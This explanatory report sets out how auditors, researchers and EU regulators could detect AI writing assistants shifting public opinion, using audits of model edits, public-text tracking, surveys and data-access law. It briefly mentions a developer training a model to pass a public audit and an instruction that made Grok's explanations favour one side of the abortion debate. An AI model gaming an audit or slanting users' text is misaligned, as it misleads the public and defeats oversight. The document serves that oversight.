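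## What monitoring could detect a shift in opinion early?

Merseyside's boycott of the *Sun* gave researchers a comparison group by accident. With writing assistants, someone has to measure opinion before it shifts, because people don't reliably remember what they used to think, as the 2023 experiment showed.

Monitoring the models' edits would give the earliest warning, because those edits can change overnight when a company updates a model. Public text would change next, as people shared what the assistants had written. People's beliefs would change last, if at all, and surveys would detect that change.

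| Signal | What to measure | How often | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to a fixed set of test texts | Average change in stance on each topic | After every known update, and weekly on a smaller set | Random variation, a new scoring model, cheerful wording scored as support |
| Public text | Stance, variety of arguments, share written with AI | Monthly or quarterly | News events, letter campaigns, outdated detectors |
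| Surveys | Average opinion, spread, people's own reasons | Two to four times a year, and around major updates | Outside events, people leaving the panel, AI-written answers |

### Testing models on the same texts

An auditor could track directional bias, the average change an assistant makes to a text's stance, by keeping a few hundred texts on each topic, half from each side. Each new version of an assistant would edit the same texts in response to the same requests. Suppose the difference in stance between the old and new versions' edits has a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100 across texts. With 400 texts, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in bias of about 2 points.

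Testing many topics at once produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 13 topics and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one per update is about 49% when nothing has changed. Lowering the risk to 0.4% per topic reduces the overall chance to about 5%, but the smallest change the auditor can reliably detect rises to almost 3 points.

The auditor should also run the same version twice to see how much its edits vary by chance. The same classifier should score old and new edits, because an update to the classifier could otherwise look like an update to the assistant. The auditor should keep some of the texts secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on a public test. People from both sides of each topic should rate a sample of the edits, since a classifier may mistake a change of tone for a change of stance.

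A test set is more informative if it includes human revisions. The 2021 student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used include these but cover only self-driving cars, so an auditor would need to collect similar drafts on other subjects.

### The audit of X

An audit also has to cover the instructions a company gives its model. Tsirtsis and colleagues demonstrated this with "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to add context to other people's posts. The feature can affect how readers understand a post, although it doesn't help anyone write one. X has published the instructions it gives Grok for this task, so the researchers could reproduce the feature through the interface that Grok's developer, xAI, offers to programmers.

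The study used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, making three claims each time, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The estimated support bias was 0.24 (plausible range 0.09 to 0.38), meaning Grok's claims agreed with pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than with pro-choice ones. The range is wide mainly because there were only 78 posts, and explaining the same post again adds less information than explaining a new one.

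To test whether Grok's instructions caused the support bias, the researchers left out each of X's four guidelines in turn. One told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think whether or not others approve.) Adding this guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20. Without it, the remaining bias was too small to distinguish from zero. Even if pro-life posts were easier to support with the facts Grok found, that could not explain the guideline's effect, because Grok explained the same posts with and without it.

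Those words don't mention abortion, so someone who read only the instructions might not have predicted the result. Testing the Grok model without X's instructions would probably have missed most of the bias too. Auditors therefore need to test finished products, and test them often, because a company can rewrite its instructions at any time. A quarterly audit could easily miss a slant that lasted two weeks before an election.

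The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016 and relied on another AI to judge the claims. Grok also searched the web and X before answering, so its claims could change in a repeat audit because the search results had changed, even if X and xAI had altered nothing. Saving the search results and giving them to both the old and new versions of Grok would remove this source of false alarms.

### Tracking arguments in public text

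An audit shows how an assistant would change a text, but not whether people send the changed version. To find out, researchers could monitor places where many people answer the same question, such as public consultations and letters pages. They would record the average stance and the unique rate, which is the share of arguments that no other text in the group substantially repeats.

To compare unique rates fairly, researchers need the same number of arguments from each period. Detecting a fall in the unique rate from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 arguments per period if the arguments were independent. In practice it would take more, because one popular argument makes many texts match at once. Researchers who switch to a new model for extracting arguments should reprocess the older texts with it, or the change of method could look like a loss of variety.

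Variety can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. If a bus crashes in the town debating a charge on drivers, half of the next month's letters may mention bus safety. A campaign group may give its supporters a template, or a new online form may attract different writers. Researchers can count copies of a template as one text and follow several towns with different debates. If variety falls in all of them soon after a major assistant is updated, a local event is an unlikely explanation.

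The most useful text data would be pairs of drafts and edits from real use, which only the companies have. A company could score the stance of both versions on its own servers and publish the average change for each topic, without releasing anyone's words. This would measure how the assistant changes the texts people bring to it, which may differ from the texts in a test set. If the company also recorded which edits people kept, it could separate the bias in the edits the assistant suggests from the bias that reaches readers.

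### How detector errors distort trends

AI-text detectors could show whether a change in public text is concentrated in texts written with AI, but their errors matter more when few texts involve AI. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical detector that flags 80% of AI texts and 2% of human ones.

| True share of AI texts | Share flagged | Share of flagged texts written by people |
|---|---|---|
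| 1% | 2.8% | 71% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 18% |
| 40% | 33.2% | 4% |

When AI writes 10% of the texts, the detector's estimate of that share happens to be almost right, because the number of AI texts it misses is close to the number of human texts it flags. But nearly a fifth of the flagged texts are human, which would make any comparison of the arguments in flagged and unflagged texts less accurate.

Trends can mislead even if the detector was accurate at first. If a new model writes more like a person and the detector catches only 60% of its texts, the flagged share falls from 9.8% to 7.8% even though people use AI as much as before. A detector might also flag more human writing each year if people pick up the language patterns of AI models. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Yakura and colleagues suggesting that people have begun to use these patterns even when they speak.

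Researchers can use texts from before ChatGPT to measure how often a detector wrongly flags older human writing, but the detector's error rate may differ on what people write now. They therefore need new samples of known origin every few months, including texts that an assistant only lightly edited, and should use the error rates measured on these samples to correct their estimates.

### How many people a survey needs

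Surveys are the only one of these signals that measures held opinion directly, but they need large samples to detect small shifts. The calculations below assume two separate surveys, called waves, of randomly chosen people whose opinions follow a bell curve. They allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a shift of *d* standard deviations in the average, each wave needs

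2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. To detect a 5% fall in spread, each wave needs (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.95)² people, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Change in the population | People needed per wave |
|---|---|
| Average shifts by 0.10 standard deviations | 1,600 |
| Average shifts by 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 |
| Average shifts by 0.03 standard deviations | 17,400 |
| Spread falls by 5% | 3,000 |

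By comparison, a poll of 1,000 people can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.125 standard deviations or larger. If the standard deviation is 24.5 points, as in the imaginary group of ten people, that is about 3 points out of 100.

A shift of 0.03 could result from a larger change among a minority. If 30% of people use an assistant to write about an issue and their opinions move by 0.1, the population's average moves by 0.03. If only 15% use it, the average moves by half as much, and the survey needs four times as many people to detect the shift, or almost 70,000 per wave. An audit is therefore likely to reveal a problem before a survey does. Auditors can find a new bias in an afternoon with a few hundred test texts, but its effect on the public may be too small for any ordinary survey to detect.

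Surveys usually need more people than the formulas give because they must weight some answers more heavily to match the population. If weighting increases the uncertainty enough to require 50% more people, detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 9,400 people per wave. The number needed to detect a change in spread depends on how opinions are distributed. A survey would need about 1,200 people if answers were distributed evenly along the scale, but many more if most people were near the middle and a few were at the far ends.

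Surveying the same people again makes a shift in average opinion much easier to detect. If people's answers in two waves have a correlation of 0.7, a panel needs about 1,900 people to detect a shift of 0.05 and 5,200 to detect one of 0.03. Researchers can also reduce the number of people needed by using an audit to predict the direction of the shift. If a new version moves texts towards gun control, they can test only for a shift in that direction, and two separate waves of about 4,900 people each would then be enough to detect a shift of 0.05.

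### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Comparing the opinions of people who use an assistant with those of people who don't may not reveal the assistant's effect, because the two groups may have differed in age, education and politics before it existed. People may also choose an assistant that shares their views, as the Republicans who preferred Grok and the Democrats who preferred Claude seem to have done. A political difference between users of the two models would then be weak evidence that either model changes opinions.

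Comparing how users' and non-users' opinions change over time removes differences that were there from the start, but the changes may still differ for reasons other than the assistant's influence. Young people may use assistants more and also be shifting their views on an issue for unrelated reasons. Someone who has just changed their mind about the charge on drivers may start using an assistant because they now want to write to the council. The comparison can also understate an assistant's influence, because non-users read what users post and may shift their opinions too.

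A good panel would therefore record which assistant people use, if any, what they write with it and on which subjects, and, with their permission, the version and date. Participants would give their opinions both on issues where audits have found a bias and on issues where they have not. If a new version changes how the assistant edits writing about gun control but not about school uniforms, it should affect opinions on gun control more. If opinions on both issues shift equally, something else is probably responsible. Participants should also list their reasons in their own words, so that researchers can see whether those reasons become more alike.

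Mitchell and colleagues point out that panel participants drop out of long studies, that volunteers may not represent everyone else, and that people may use a chatbot differently if they know someone is recording them. If a fifth of the participants leave between two waves, researchers need to start with about 2,400 people to end with 1,900. They also need to check whether those who left had different opinions or used AI more.

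What people type may be an unreliable measure of their opinions, even if it might be easier to use than a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models that estimate psychological traits from text can be poor substitutes for validated questionnaires. Assisted writing adds a further difficulty, because the text may show the assistant's stance instead of the writer's.

### Learning from staggered releases

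Software companies often give a new version to some users before others. If a company chose those users at random, researchers could survey both groups before the release and again weeks or months later. Outside events and existing differences would affect both groups about equally, so a larger change in the group with the new version would be good evidence that the version caused the difference.

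Suppose the new version moves the opinions of people who write about an issue by 0.1 standard deviations more than the old one does. Researchers need about 940 people in each group if everyone in the study writes about the issue, and almost 10,500 if only 30% do, again assuming a correlation of 0.7 between waves. The main comparison should still include everyone in both groups, because the version might affect who uses it for political writing.

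Most early releases are too short to show a slow change in opinion. A company could keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several months. It could also release the new version to whole communities at a time, so that fewer people in the comparison group would read posts written with it.

If the release is not random, researchers can compare places or languages that received an update at different times. This is weaker evidence than a random release would give, because companies may release a product first where people are most eager to use it. Comparing opinions just before and after a single worldwide update is weaker still, since an election, a scandal or another company's update could happen in the same month. Researchers can reduce the risk of fooling themselves by publishing their predictions before the update, including which opinions they expect to change and in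 which direction.

### When AI answers the survey

Online surveys are especially unreliable for this purpose because participants can ask an assistant to answer for them. The survey then measures a mixture of people's opinions and the model's answers. If AI writes 5% of the answers and those answers are on average one standard deviation from the public's, the measured average moves by 0.05 standard deviations, the same shift that takes 6,300 people to detect. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but leave this bias in place, so the wrong result would look more certain.

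AI-generated survey answers can also make opinions look less varied. If 10% of answers come from a model that always picks the public's average position, the measured spread falls by about 5%, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Comparisons between people who have a new version of an assistant and people who don't are particularly prone to error, because those with the new version may also use it to fill in the questionnaire. Its bias would then appear in their answers immediately, even if the version were released to people at random. Researchers could mistake this real difference in answers for a difference in belief.

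The best protection against AI-written survey answers is to interview part of the sample in person, where participants have less chance to consult an assistant. If the shift appears online but not in these interviews, AI-written answers are a likely cause, although people also answer some questions differently when talking to an interviewer. To separate these two effects, researchers would need in-person interviews from every wave, starting before the update. They can also check for unusually fast or nearly identical answers, but a capable assistant could avoid both.

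### What existing programs track

Some of the necessary data already exist. Pew Research Center's surveys and OpenAI's usage figures can show how many people an assistant might reach, but not whether it changes their opinions.

Companies that develop the most advanced models also test for manipulation. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these companies lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a group of companies that signed the code was still working on how to identify manipulation scenarios at its third meeting. A test designed to find deliberate manipulation could easily miss a small, unintended bias in ordinary edits.

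Most evidence on writing assistants so far comes from separate academic studies that nobody repeats on a schedule. Mitchell and colleagues, whose team includes Google researchers, call for long-term data and measures of how people change as they use AI. No program appears to combine regular audits of edits, records of assistant use and repeated surveys of the same people.

### What EU law requires

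Two EU laws could require some of this monitoring. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and sets stricter rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act covers AI models and systems.

| Provision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DSA Article 34, risk assessment by very large platforms such as X and LinkedIn | In force |
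| DSA Articles 34 and 40 for ChatGPT | Apply from January 2027 |
| DSA Article 40(4), access to internal data for approved researchers | Process open since October 2025 |
| AI Act Article 55, risk assessment for the most advanced models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence votes | Postponed to December 2027 |

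Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count a bias in edited posts as a systemic risk, because researchers have not yet shown that such bias affects public debate or voting. The European Commission has applied the law to AI features for other harms. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into X over sexualized images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

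ChatGPT will soon have the same duties. The European Commission classified it as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But this classification rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function might count as a related system that OpenAI must also assess, though this is unsettled. The question matters for writing assistance because people can ask ChatGPT to rewrite a letter without searching the web. Assistants built into word processors probably fall outside Article 34, since a word processor is neither a platform nor a search engine.

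Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that may pose systemic risks, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, to evaluate the models and assess and reduce the risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, so Tsirtsis and colleagues' description of the act as not yet in force is out of date. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, require changes, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover.

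The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks developers must address. A strong political bias could arguably count among these risks, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think bias in a user's text is unlikely to reach the threshold. Article 55 also focuses on the model, while the bias in X's feature came mainly from an instruction X had added.

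Other parts of the AI Act have similar gaps. The high-risk rules, which won't apply until December 2, 2027, cover systems intended to influence votes, so they would exclude an ordinary assistant with an accidental bias. The act's ban on harmful manipulation already applies. It might cover a company that secretly made its assistant one-sided, but it would be much harder to apply to an unintended bias.

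New transparency rules may make public text easier to study. Since August 2026, AI-generated or altered content has had to carry machine-readable marks, according to the Commission. If the marks survive copying and editing, researchers could rely less on detectors. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Many AI-assisted opinion pieces would therefore need no label.

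Enforcement will depend partly on staffing. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people just before it gained its new powers. The unit would have to examine political bias alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

### Getting data from companies

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers who meet certain criteria can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts. To get internal data, they first need a national regulator to approve their application.

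The process for requesting internal data started slowly. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, some concerning AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that nobody had yet obtained access. By September, the research organization AlgorithmWatch was using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

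Writing assistants are difficult to study in practice because drafts can reveal political opinions and private details. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that collecting as little personal data as possible may itself help reduce systemic risks. Requesting average changes in stance by topic, version and week would fit this approach better than requesting the drafts. Researchers would also need the dates of changes to the model and its instructions, and the number of people who used each version.

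Researchers would not have to prove that assistants are changing public opinion before requesting data under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers research that helps detect systemic risks. The lack of evidence of harm makes Article 34 hard to apply, but it could itself be a reason to request the data.
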